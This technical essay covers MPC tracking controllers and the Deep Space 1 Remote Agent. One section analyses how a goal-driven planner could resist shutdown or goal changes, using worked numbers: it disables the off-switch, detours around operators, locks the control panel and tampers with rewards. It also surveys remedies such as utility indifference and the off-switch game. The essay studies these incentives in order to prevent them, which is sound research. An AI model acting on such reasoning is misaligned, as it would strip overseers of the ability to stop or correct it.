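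The general version has the same problem because its terminal set surrounds the old target. Ferramosca, Limon and colleagues warn in *MPC for tracking with optimal closed-loop performance* that a controller may lose feasibility when its operating point changes and then fail to follow the new target.

Engineers can deal with this in several ways. With plans of ten steps, every target in the example would be feasible from every starting point, but longer plans take more computation. The software could work out a new horizon and terminal set for each new target, though this may take too long while the system is running. Designers could do those calculations in advance for a fixed list of targets, but operators could then choose only from that list. Or the controller could reject the new target and continue towards the old one, for which it still has an allowed plan. This would obey the constraints,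 but the operator's correction would have no effect.

One compromise is a reference governor, a separate unit that adjusts the operator's target before passing it to the controller, so that the controller can satisfy its constraints (*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, 2023).

### An artificial target

Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008), in *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, moved this adjustment into the optimization itself. Their controller chooses an artificial target $a$ along with its commands. The plan has to end at $a$, and the operator's target $r$ appears only in the cost, which charges for the distance between the two. For the small example, a simple version is

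$$\min_{u_0,u_1,u_2,\,a} \; \sum_{k=0}^{2} \big[(x_k-a)^2 + u_k^2\big] + T\,(a-r)^2$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \quad 0 \le x_k \le 10, \quad |u_k| \le 1, \quad x_3 = a, \quad 0 \le a \le 10,$$

where the weight $T$ sets how strongly the optimizer prefers artificial targets close to the real one.

None of the constraints contains the target $r$, so every plan that was allowed before the operator changes the target is still allowed afterward. The controller can shift its old plan, keep the old artificial target and add a step that stays there. This restores recursive feasibility for any series of targets. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, state the theorem for linear systems and every value of $r$, including values that the system cannot reach or that lie outside its limits.

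Feasibility alone would allow the controller to stay at an artificial target forever. Limon and colleagues rule this out by showing that moving the artificial target slightly towards the real one always lowers the total cost. Suppose that $x$ and $a$ are both 5, the real target is 9 and $T = 1$. If the optimizer moves $a$ by 0.1, getting $x$ there adds about 0.016 to the total cost, while the penalty for missing the real target falls by 0.79. For small moves, the travel cost grows with the square of the distance, while the reduction in the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so the reduction is larger when the move is small enough.

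The table shows what happens in the example when $x$ starts at 2, the operator asks for 9 and $T$ is very large.

| Step | $x$ | Artificial target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 9 |

At first the controller can set its artificial target no further than 5. The artificial target then moves ahead of $x$ until it reaches 9. No controller could bring $x$ to 9 in fewer than seven steps, and this one takes longer because its cost function also penalizes movement, which makes it slow down near the end.

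If the operator asks for 12, the artificial target rises to slightly below 10 and $x$ settles there. It stops short of 10 because the proof requires artificial targets to be strictly inside the limits, though the designer can make this margin as small as they like. Limon and colleagues used a margin of 1% in a simulation with two state variables, each limited to values between −5 and 5. They set the target for the first variable to 4.95, then to −5.5 and then to 2. The controller reached 4.95 and 2, and for −5.5 it went to the nearest value it was allowed to hold.

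An artificial target also lets the controller start from more places. In the small example with a fixed target of 4, ordinary MPC can find a plan only if $x$ starts between 1 and 7. With an artificial target, it can find a plan from anywhere between 0 and 10, because it can always plan to stay where it is. Krupa and colleagues found a similar difference in a system with a position and a speed, and noted that the difference shrinks as the horizon gets longer.

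This is a strong result for correctability. Within the model, no target can make the controller break a constraint or leave it without a command, even if the target was mistyped or chosen to cause damage, so the operator does not have to know which targets are safe to enter.

But with the operator's target back in the cost, the controller no longer reports that a target is impossible. A large difference between $a$ and $r$ is not a clear sign of an impossible target, because the difference is also large at the start of a long but feasible move. For linear systems, the point where the controller will eventually settle depends on the target and the limits but not on the current state, so the software can calculate that point as soon as the operator enters the target and display it before anything moves.

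The convergence theorem for linear systems also assumes that the limits form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A building with a long wall across it doesn't meet this condition, so the delivery robot from the first section could get stuck at the wall, with an artificial target right beside it, even though feasibility is still guaranteed.

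Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear MPC for Tracking Piece-Wise Constant Reference Signals*. *Model Predictive Control for Tracking Bounded References With Arbitrary Dynamics* (2025) covers targets that keep moving within some bound. Krupa and colleagues describe a version where the operator supplies prices and the controller looks for the cheapest way to run the system. The controller stays feasible whenever the prices change, but the proof does not guarantee that it converges to the cheapest operating point for every new set of prices.

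### Constraints and penalties

In all these results, no target can push the system past its limits, because the limits are constraints. Suppose the designer of the small example removes the upper limit and instead charges a penalty of $w$ for each unit above 10. If the operator asks for 12, the controller settles at the value of $x$ that minimizes

$$(x-12)^2 + w \cdot \max(0,\; x-10).$$

For $x > 10$, this expression has slope $2(x-12) + w$, which is zero at $x = 12 - w/2$. With $w = 1$, the controller settles at 11.5, which is 1.5 above the limit of 10. It settles at 10 only if $w$ is at least 4.

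A penalty large enough to produce the same result as the constraint is called an exact penalty. At $x = 10$, moving one small unit closer to the target lowers the objective by about 4 times that unit, so with a penalty of 4 or more per unit, crossing the limit brings no gain. The theorem for larger problems follows the same reasoning. According to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), an exact penalty preserves the controller's optimal behaviour whenever all the constraints can be satisfied.

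The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. If the designer uses the penalty $w(x-10)^2$, a small violation is hardly penalized, so the controller always goes a little past the limit. It settles at 11 when $w = 1$, at 10.4 when $w = 4$ and at 10.02 when $w = 100$. Designers who want an exact penalty therefore include a term proportional to the violation.

The weight needed also depends on the target. For a target $r$ above 10, the penalty in the example is exact only if

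$$w \;\ge\; 2\,(r-10).$$

A weight of 4 is enough for a target of 12, but if the operator later asks for 20, the same weight lets $x$ go to 18. This is a particular problem for goal-parameterized systems, because engineers may tune the penalties on ordinary targets and see the controller stay within every limit, but an unusual target can then outweigh those penalties. No fixed weight is large enough for every target in this example, so the designer has to restrict the targets that the controller accepts or keep the limit as a constraint.

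Exact penalties have another use in controllers with artificial targets. These controllers can choose $a$ different from $r$, so they may act less efficiently than ordinary MPC even when the real target is within reach. For example, with $x = 8$, $r = 9$ and $T = 1$, the small controller first aims at about 8.4 and moves 0.24, while ordinary MPC would move 0.63. Limon and colleagues reduce this loss by making $T$ large. Krupa and colleagues note that the loss disappears if the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two targets and has a large enough weight, because the optimizer then chooses $a = r$ whenever it can.

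Constraints protect limits more reliably, but engineers still use penalties, mainly because a controller with strict constraints can end up with no command to give. Suppose a disturbance pushes $x$ to 10.5. Every plan has to start from the current state, which already breaks the limit, so no plan is allowed. The controller then stops working just when $x$ needs to come back down. A controller with a penalty would still plan a way to bring $x$ back below the limit.

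*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) softens constraints because strict ones can leave the optimizer without a solution, in which case an auxiliary controller has to take over. Failures to find a solution are to be expected when engineers control a nonlinear machine with a linear model, because disturbances, model errors and state-estimation errors can all move the system away from its predicted state.

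To soften a constraint, the designer adds a slack variable $\varepsilon_k$, which measures how far the plan exceeds the limit at step $k$:

$$x_k \le 10 + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \ge 0,$$

and puts a penalty on $\varepsilon_k$ in the cost. Rawlings and colleagues recommend different treatment for commands and states. Limits on commands are usually physical. A valve cannot open further than fully open, whatever the controller requests, so these limits stay strict. Limits on states and outputs are often things that people want but that disturbances may make impossible, and designers of industrial controllers commonly soften them. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) combines soft constraints with an artificial target. It keeps strict limits only on the first command, the one that the machine is about to carry out, and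 its optimization always has a solution if the horizon is long enough.

A designer can also place the soft limit slightly inside the real one. In the example, a penalty that starts at 9.8 raises the cost before $x$ reaches 10. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (2024) uses such a margin so that the cost rises early enough for the controller to prevent a violation.

An exact penalty with suitable limits on the targets gives much of the benefit of both methods. The controller behaves as if the constraints were strict while an allowed plan exists, and it still returns a command when none exists. But the guarantee is weaker, because that command may violate the limits. This may be a good trade-off for a temperature that affects product quality. For a pressure that could burst a tank, the plant also needs a relief valve or an automatic shutdown that does not depend on the controller.

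### Disturbances and errors in the model

The proof by shifting assumes that the system moves to exactly the state the model predicted. Rawlings and colleagues state that their basic theorems hold when there is no disturbance, no error in the model and no uncertainty about the current state. Otherwise the system may drift into a state from which no allowed plan exists.

Ordinary MPC can often tolerate small disturbances because replanning from the measured state corrects many errors. Rawlings and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, small enough disturbances leave the system close to its target. Their proof covers limits on commands but not on states along the way. A related theorem guarantees that some level of disturbance is tolerable if the lowest achievable value of the controller's objective varies continuously with the state, as it does for linear systems with linear limits.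 The theorem doesn't specify that level, which engineers would need to know before relying on the guarantee.

Without continuity, even a tiny disturbance can keep the controller from reaching its target. Rawlings and colleagues give an example, due to Teel, in which the state has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the controller has to bring both to zero in two steps. Whenever $x_1$ is not zero, the only allowed plan first sets $x_1$ to zero and $x_2$ to the length of the state vector, then sets $x_2$ to zero. From $(1, 1)$, for example, the system goes to $(0, \sqrt{2})$ and then to $(0, 0)$. This controller provably reaches its target when there is no disturbance. But if a constant disturbance, however small, keeps $x_1$ just above zero, the controller repeats the first move forever and $x_2$ grows without limit.

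Proofs for robust MPC account for disturbances. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{W}$ of possible disturbances, and the controller must obey its constraints for every disturbance in the set. One way to ensure this is to check each possible series of disturbances, but Rawlings and colleagues estimate that doing so can require more than a million constraints in industrial process control. They prefer tube MPC, which needs far less computation while the system runs.

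A tube controller plans a central path $\bar{x}$ with commands $\bar{u}$ as if there were no disturbances. A simple correction then pulls the real state $x$ back towards this path:

$$u = \bar{u} + K\,(x - \bar{x}).$$

For a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, the error $e = x - \bar{x}$ follows

$$e_{k+1} = (A+BK)\,e_k + w_k.$$

If the designer chooses $K$ well, old errors fade as new disturbances arrive, and the total error stays within a fixed region. The tube is this region drawn around every point of the central path. The designer calculates the region's size in advance and tightens the constraints on the central path by that amount, so the real state obeys the original constraints as long as the central path obeys the tightened ones.

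In the small example, suppose that a disturbance can push $x$ by up to 0.2 per step in either direction and that the correction removes half of the error at each step, so $K = -1/2$. The error can then never exceed

$$0.2 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = 0.4.$$

The central path must therefore stay between 0.4 and 9.6. The correction may need up to 0.2 of the available movement, which leaves 0.8 per step for the central path. The central path now takes at least nine steps to get from 2 to 9, instead of seven. If the operator asks for 12, the central path settles at about 9.6, and the real state stays between 9.2 and 10.

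Robustness therefore makes the controller slower and reduces its range, even when no disturbance occurs. Both effects grow with the size of the disturbances that the designer wants to cover. If disturbances could reach 1 per step, the correction might need all of the available movement, leaving none for the central path. Overestimating the size of the tube also restricts the controller more than necessary. In an example with two state variables, Rawlings and colleagues approximated the tube's size by following the disturbances over a few steps. With three steps, the estimate was so cautious that the tightened constraints left no allowed states, and the controller needed an estimate based on at least four.

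*Robust tube-based MPC for tracking of constrained linear systems with additive disturbances* (Limon, Alvarado and colleagues, 2010) combines tubes with artificial targets, and Krupa and colleagues restate the resulting theorem. If the controller starts with an allowed plan, it will have one at every later step, whatever target the operator sets and whatever disturbances from $\mathcal{W}$ occur. The output approaches a small region around the target, or around the nearest value that the tightened constraints allow.

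A designer can treat errors in the model as disturbances too, if they know how large those errors can be. Measurements may provide a credible limit for a model based on well-understood physics, but finding one for a world model learned from data is much harder. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020) notes that if the disturbances have no upper limit, as with the bell-shaped distributions common in statistics, designers can guarantee recursive feasibility only with some probability.

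Rawlings and colleagues warn that robust controllers are "robust only to the specified uncertainties". A stuck valve, a broken sensor or a gust stronger than any in $\mathcal{W}$ violates the theorem's assumptions, and the controller may then fail just as ordinary MPC does. They add that systems may always need separate procedures to detect faults and recover safely.

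## When a planner has reason to resist being stopped or given a new goal

The proofs about planners and MPC controllers treat the goal as an external input. The model leaves out the operator who enters the goal, the panel that stores it and the switch that cuts the power. This suggests that people should find a planner easy to stop or redirect, because it pursues whatever goal it has and attaches no value to its own operation. Whether this argument holds depends on what the model contains and what the planner's actions can affect.

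Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that programmers can easily make a simple system shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when the system can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or keeping people away from the button. Even without a programmed survival instinct, a good enough planner takes into account that it won't reach its goal if it is switched off.

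### An off-switch in the model

Suppose the delivery robot is five steps from room A. Its planner multiplies the value of arriving by 0.95 for each step, so a direct trip is worth $0.95^5 = 0.774$. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives.

If the model leaves out the switch, the planner predicts that the robot will reach room A. Disabling the switch would only waste a step, so the robot goes straight there. It could still break the switch by accident, because nothing in the model counts against doing so. A planner can also cut off contact with its operators without modelling them, as the planner on the EO-1 satellite did when it dropped a ground contact.

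If the model includes the switch but no action affects the chance that someone uses it, the planner multiplies the value of every plan by 0.8. The direct trip is now worth 0.619 and is still the best plan.

Now add an action that disables the switch and takes one step:

$$\text{disable: } 0.95^6 = 0.735, \qquad \text{leave alone: } 0.8 \times 0.95^5 = 0.619.$$

The planner disables the switch. If $p$ is the chance that someone switches the robot off, disabling the switch is the better plan whenever $0.95 > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.05$. The distance to the room cancels out of the comparison. A planner that ignored delay and maximized only the chance of arriving would disable the switch however small $p$ was.

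If the people who might use the switch work along one corridor, a detour around them has the same effect as disabling it, and the planner would take up to four extra steps to avoid them ($0.95^9 = 0.630$). A *dont-disturb* rule like the one Weld and Etzioni proposed could forbid the planner to disable the switch, but it would still allow the detour. A penalty for disabling the switch would have to exceed 0.116 here, and ten times that if arriving were worth ten times as much. Soares and colleagues object more generally that a penalty leaves the system searching for a form of resistance that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never runs that search.

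The robot in this example stops at once if someone presses the switch in time. But a system that obeys a stop command may still prevent people from giving one, and tests can miss this. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, measures only whether agents comply with a request they have already received.

### The goal setting as part of the world

An operator who changes the goal can threaten a plan in the same way. Suppose the robot is heading for room A and there is a 0.2 chance the operator will change the setting to room B, after which the robot would never visit A. The robot can lock the control panel or change the setting to "stay here", each of which takes one step. The planner's choice depends on which goal it uses to score its plans and on what it predicts about its own later behaviour. The table assumes that room B is as far away as room A.

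| How the planner scores and predicts | Leave the panel alone | Lock the panel | Set the goal to "stay here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by A, and predicts that it will pursue A whatever the panel shows | **0.774** | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Scores by A, and predicts that it will pursue whatever the panel shows | 0.619 | **0.735** | 0 |
| Scores by whatever goal the panel shows at the time | 0.774 | 0.735 | **0.95** |

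A planner pursuing A therefore prevents a change to B if its model includes the goal setting, predicts that the setting will control later actions, and contains an action that protects the setting without too large a penalty. The two goals also have to conflict. If the robot would visit B and then go on to A, the change would only delay it. With these numbers, the planner locks the panel if the robot would reach A after the tenth step, and otherwise leaves it alone.

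Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same three designs, with a reward function in place of the goal. In their grid world, the intended task is to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can change it by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive makes both objects rewarding and collects both. An agent that scores plans by its current function and foresees the effect of a correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that scores plans by its current function but ignores future changes to it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it gathers diamonds once the user corrects the function.

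Everitt and colleagues prove that a planner with this last design has no reason to influence its reward function, under two assumptions. The function must score only states of the world, and it must affect the world only through the agent's own decisions. The second assumption fails if, for instance, people can read the robot's goal on a display and react to it, and the planner may then have a reason to change the display. The planner also has no reason to protect its goal from accidents. It can waste work too, since the robot may carry rocks to the goal area and later have to remove them if its goal changes.

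### Short horizons and re-reading the goal

A planner with a five-step horizon finds no value in disabling the switch at first, because disabling it and then reaching room A takes six steps. But the short horizon protects the switch for only one step. Suppose the 0.2 chance that someone switches the robot off is spread evenly over the trip. After one step, the room is four steps away and the remaining chance is about 0.16. Disabling the switch and then reaching the room now takes five steps, which fits within the horizon, so the planner disables the switch.

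A planner with a two-step horizon would never disable the switch, because by the time a plan that includes doing so fits within two steps, the remaining chance of being stopped is below 0.05. But such a planner needs another program to supply nearby targets, and that program may plan far enough ahead to have the same reason to disable the switch.

A value function can also undo the effect of a short horizon. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and then uses a learned estimate of what will follow. If the estimate is accurate, it assigns a value of 0.774 to the state in which the switch is disabled and the robot is five steps from its goal, so disabling the switch is again worth $0.95 \times 0.774 = 0.735$. Designers often shorten the search this way to save computation, so the number of steps searched doesn't reliably show how far ahead a system effectively plans.

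Re-reading the goal at every step makes a change of goal take effect quickly, but it doesn't determine whether the planner will allow the change. A planner that re-reads its goal and predicts that it will keep doing so is in the second row of the table, and it locks the panel. Ordinary MPC is in the first row. The controller reads the target at each step but treats it as fixed during each optimization, so no plan can gain by influencing it. Some controllers use a schedule of future targets, which is also harmless as long as the model treats the schedule as independent of the controller's actions.

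### Balancing the value of shutdown

If a planner resists being switched off because it assigns a low value to the robot being off, a designer could raise that value. Call the value $c$. Leaving the switch alone is then worth $0.619 + 0.2c$, which is better than disabling the switch if $c$ is above about 0.58. But if $c$ is above about 0.83 and the robot can press its own switch in one step, the planner will have the robot switch itself off.

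Soares and colleagues prove in a general model that too low a reward for shutdown makes it worthwhile for the system to prevent the button press, and too high a reward makes it worthwhile to cause one. In the second case, a system that cannot reach its own button might behave badly so that people press it. The safe range of rewards exists only because interfering with the switch takes a step. The less the planner loses by taking that step, the narrower the range becomes, shrinking towards the single value 0.774, the value of the trip when nobody interferes.

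The range also depends on the goal. For a room ten steps away, it is about 0.45 to 0.64. A credit of 0.7 works for the nearer room but would make the robot switch itself off if an operator chose the farther one. As with the penalties in MPC, a credit tuned on ordinary goals can fail on others.

A technique called utility indifference, due to Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the credit for each action. Let $U_N$ be the system's normal objective and $U_S$ an objective that rewards shutting down. After a first action $a$, the system maximizes $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

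$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a].$$

The expected value is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, whatever the system does first. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. Before a press, it behaves as though nobody will ever press the button.

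This last property causes two failures. First, if the system writes software for heavy construction machines, it will make no effort to ensure that they obey the shutdown button, because their response matters only if someone presses it. Second, suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The system can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then implies heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and $f$ raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, although doing so does not make heads more likely.

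### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can change what a system learns by trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

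Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, rather than as an event in its environment. Whether the robot then learns the intended task depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules adjust the estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ towards these quantities:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

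Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $s'$ the next state. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if an interruption forced a different one, so interruptions do not bias its estimates in the long run. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, even if it was forced, so the robot learns to avoid places where it gets interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in their sense and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by having it use the action its own policy would have chosen.

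The proofs assume a finite world in which the system can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. Early in training, interruptions must also sometimes fail to take effect, or the system might never explore what happens past the point of interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily adapt methods that adjust a policy directly. They also note that a nightly interruption at a fixed hour needs a different solution, because people would want the system to prepare by leaving its work in a safe state.

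The theorem is about what a system learns to do in the limit, and Everitt and colleagues note that it does not spell out the effect on incentives. A planner gets similar protection if it plans as though it will not be interrupted, but loses it if its model starts to predict interruptions and count them as losses.

### Uncertainty about the goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot tries to achieve what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait so that the person can stop it.

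For example, suppose the robot estimates that going to room A has a 0.8 chance of being worth 1 to the operator and a 0.2 chance of being worth −2, perhaps because a meeting is in progress. Going at once has an expected value of 0.4. Waiting for the operator to decide is worth 0.8 if the operator always decides correctly, because the operator prevents the bad visit. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.8 - 1.2e$, which is better than going at once if $e$ is below one third.

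Now suppose the robot models the operator as part of the environment, someone who switches it off 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the meeting. Waiting is then worth only $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, so the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has a positive reason to wait if it models the person as having a fixed chance of switching it off. They also prove that a robot certain of the person's preferences has reason to keep the switch only if that person decides perfectly.

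Goal-parameterized systems normally treat the goal they receive as settled, which can give them reason to resist being stopped or given a new one. A designer could instead have the system treat an instruction such as "go to room A" as evidence about what the operator wants. But the system might then treat a later instruction as weak evidence and not follow it, a danger that Everitt and colleagues identify in agents that learn their objective from users. The operator would lose some of the direct control that makes it attractive to supply the goal separately.

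The result has other limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot can learn the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, learn the information and then decide. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work by Garber and colleagues shows that private information can make even an aligned agent resist shutdown. Too much uncertainty also makes the robot less useful. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty corrects mistakes in how a system learns its objective. For example, a system told to maximize people's internal satisfaction might study which drugs produce the most satisfaction, yet still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them.

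### How general is the problem?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how many objectives favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in room A, room B, room C or the off state, and only the long-run reward matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. The off state has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids shutdown.

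Their theorems use symmetry to extend this argument to many environments. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid an irreversible shutdown state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the bound for one small environment from half of the reassignments to three quarters. It also extends the theory to decision-makers that people can redirect by changing a parameter, such as a system that takes its goal as an input. The feature that makes such a system easy to redirect therefore helps satisfy the theorem's conditions.

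The count gives every reassignment equal weight, but engineers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observed worlds. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading theorems.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines two later results. Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, and argue that most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown in new situations. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new cases, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Elliott Thornley's result is that an agent will prevent the shutdown button from being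 pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it and doesn't care about the act of interfering itself. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down also gives the agent information. An agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

This objection is persuasive for systems whose training has given them some concern for what people want, but it hardly applies to the delivery robot's planner, whose only objective is to reach room A. The planner's calculation also doesn't depend on counting reward functions, because its goal and model are known. For the same reason, the calculation doesn't show how many real systems have goals and models of this kind.

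Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even randomly chosen desires produce some bias towards preserving those desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A program in the second row of the table would lock the panel whichever view is right, because that plan scores highest.

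### Newer remedies

One recent proposal is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on small grids where pressing a button lengthens the game. The agents learned to choose among the possible lengths at random and to collect as many coins as they could within each length. An agent like this has no reason to prevent shutdown merely to gain time. Thorstad points out that it also gives up useful time when nobody objects to its continuing, and that the loss can be as large as the number of coins available only in a longer game.

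*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies a given goal so that the system accepts updates. The method applies to any goal. The paper reports that it satisfies four of the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues, and it gives an extension for the remaining one, which concerns the systems an agent builds. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the system's final goal, so that a system that escaped control would switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the danger that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

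Other proposals give stop commands absolute priority over the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that one of these, by Benavoli and colleagues, works only if the surrounding equipment can bring the system to a safe state. For example, a robot carrying a hot load down a staircase needs equipment that can make it and its load safe when it is told to stop.

### Older planners and learned world models

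Older planners were easy to stop partly because their models left out their operators. Classical planning usually assumes that only the planner's own actions change the world, so the domain model cannot represent someone pressing a switch. Ordinary MPC treats its target as fixed in every prediction. These omissions removed any reason to resist, but a more accurate model could restore one. Suppose operators take over a plant whenever its temperature passes a certain level. A controller whose model included this habit could keep the reading just below that level, even if the operators had good reason to intervene.

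A world model learned from data may include people's habits of stopping or redirecting robots, even if nobody chose to add them. Recordings of robots in offices will show people pressing switches, blocking corridors and entering new destinations. A network trained to predict what happens next can learn that robots tend to stop moving in certain places, without having any variable that engineers could recognize as an off-switch. If it also predicts that some action makes stopping less likely, a planner using the network has reason to take that action.

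This leads to resistance only if the data contain enough evidence about both the interruptions and the actions that prevent them, the search finds those actions, and the planner looks far enough ahead to count the benefit. Better prediction and longer planning horizons make these conditions more likely to hold. More accurate predictions of people don't solve the problem by themselves, because a planner whose only goal is to reach room A only has to predict when the operator is likely to intervene, not why.

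Designers could delete every recording in which someone stopped the robot, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Designers could also have the planner predict what would have happened without the interruption, as the safer design in Everitt and colleagues' analysis does for changes of goal. To do this, they would have to identify the interruptions in the data, but a recording may not show whether a robot stopped because someone switched it off or because its battery ran out.

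## The flight record of planners on spacecraft

NASA has used planners to control several spacecraft, and detailed accounts exist for three of the missions. The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. Another planner ran aboard the Earth-observing satellite EO-1 from 2003 to 2017, and a third has scheduled the Perseverance rover's work on Mars since October 2023. Each planner could fail because of a wrong domain model, a software bug or a badly chosen goal.

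### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Remote Agent from three main programs. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive broke each task into commands, and a diagnosis program worked out from sensor readings which components had failed. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day on navigation, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner used these to work out when to photograph asteroids, turn the spacecraft and thrust. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the spacecraft's slow processor.

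Nayak and colleagues report that tests on the cheaper simulators exposed more than 800 bugs in six months. The team filed 580 formal problem reports over two years, not counting many bugs that developers fixed on the spot. Of the 580 reports, 233 concerned the planner. About 45% of those 233 were about its domain model, and fewer than 10% were about its search program.

Two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project cut the required thrusting from about four days to about 12 hours and decided that the agent should not switch off the camera, because doing so might affect temperatures. The team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. The planner's code didn't have to change, but the shorter schedule had no slack, so the planner had to undo earlier choices more often and sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. Earlier tests had not revealed this problem. They were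 also based on a maximum turn time of 20 minutes, when some turns took over an hour.

The team had no time to rebuild the test suite. It designed the two-day scenario to avoid the known trouble spots and ran 88 new tests, with plans starting at or near the times when the plan's structure would change. These tests exposed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

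From January 1999, a review board had to approve every change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix would have altered a system that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat those tests. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and choose goals and settings that would keep the agent from triggering it.

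The experiment began on 17 May 1999. The engineers soon noticed that the planner was backtracking much more than it had in the ground test. They traced the difference to the file of asteroids to photograph, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on the ground. The planner was therefore solving a problem that had not been part of that test, but it still found a correct plan.

Nayak and colleagues reasonably count this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes of goal. But the people in charge did not know exactly which goals their spacecraft had. A planner can work just as smoothly on the wrong goal file as on the right one, and they discovered the discrepancy only because they were plotting the planner's search.

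The next morning, the agent failed to switch off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This could happen only if one part got ahead of the other at a particular moment, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The spacecraft was in no danger. Controllers sent the agent simple commands to learn more about the problem and then ended the run, which had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives.

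The team found the bug that afternoon and wrote a patch. It also designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight, in about ten hours, to cover the remaining objectives. The Deep Space 1 project accepted the new scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. The agent therefore flew again with new goals but without the bug fixed. The team prepared a backup procedure in case the deadlock recurred, but it did not.

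In this case, the goals were easier to change than the software. The new scenario relied on functions that the team had already tested, whereas a mistake in the patch could have affected the execution of any plan. But the new goals still had to be tested, and the two-day scenario had shown that a change of goals alone could make the planner fail. The project also judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. It might have decided differently if the run had been longer or the bug more dangerous. Bernard and colleagues call writing the goal file a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform.

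The agent was easier to stop than to repair. A single command could disable it completely, either from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection, the ordinary flight software that watches for dangerous conditions. The engineers let the agent react to a fault slightly earlier than fault protection would. If the agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault.

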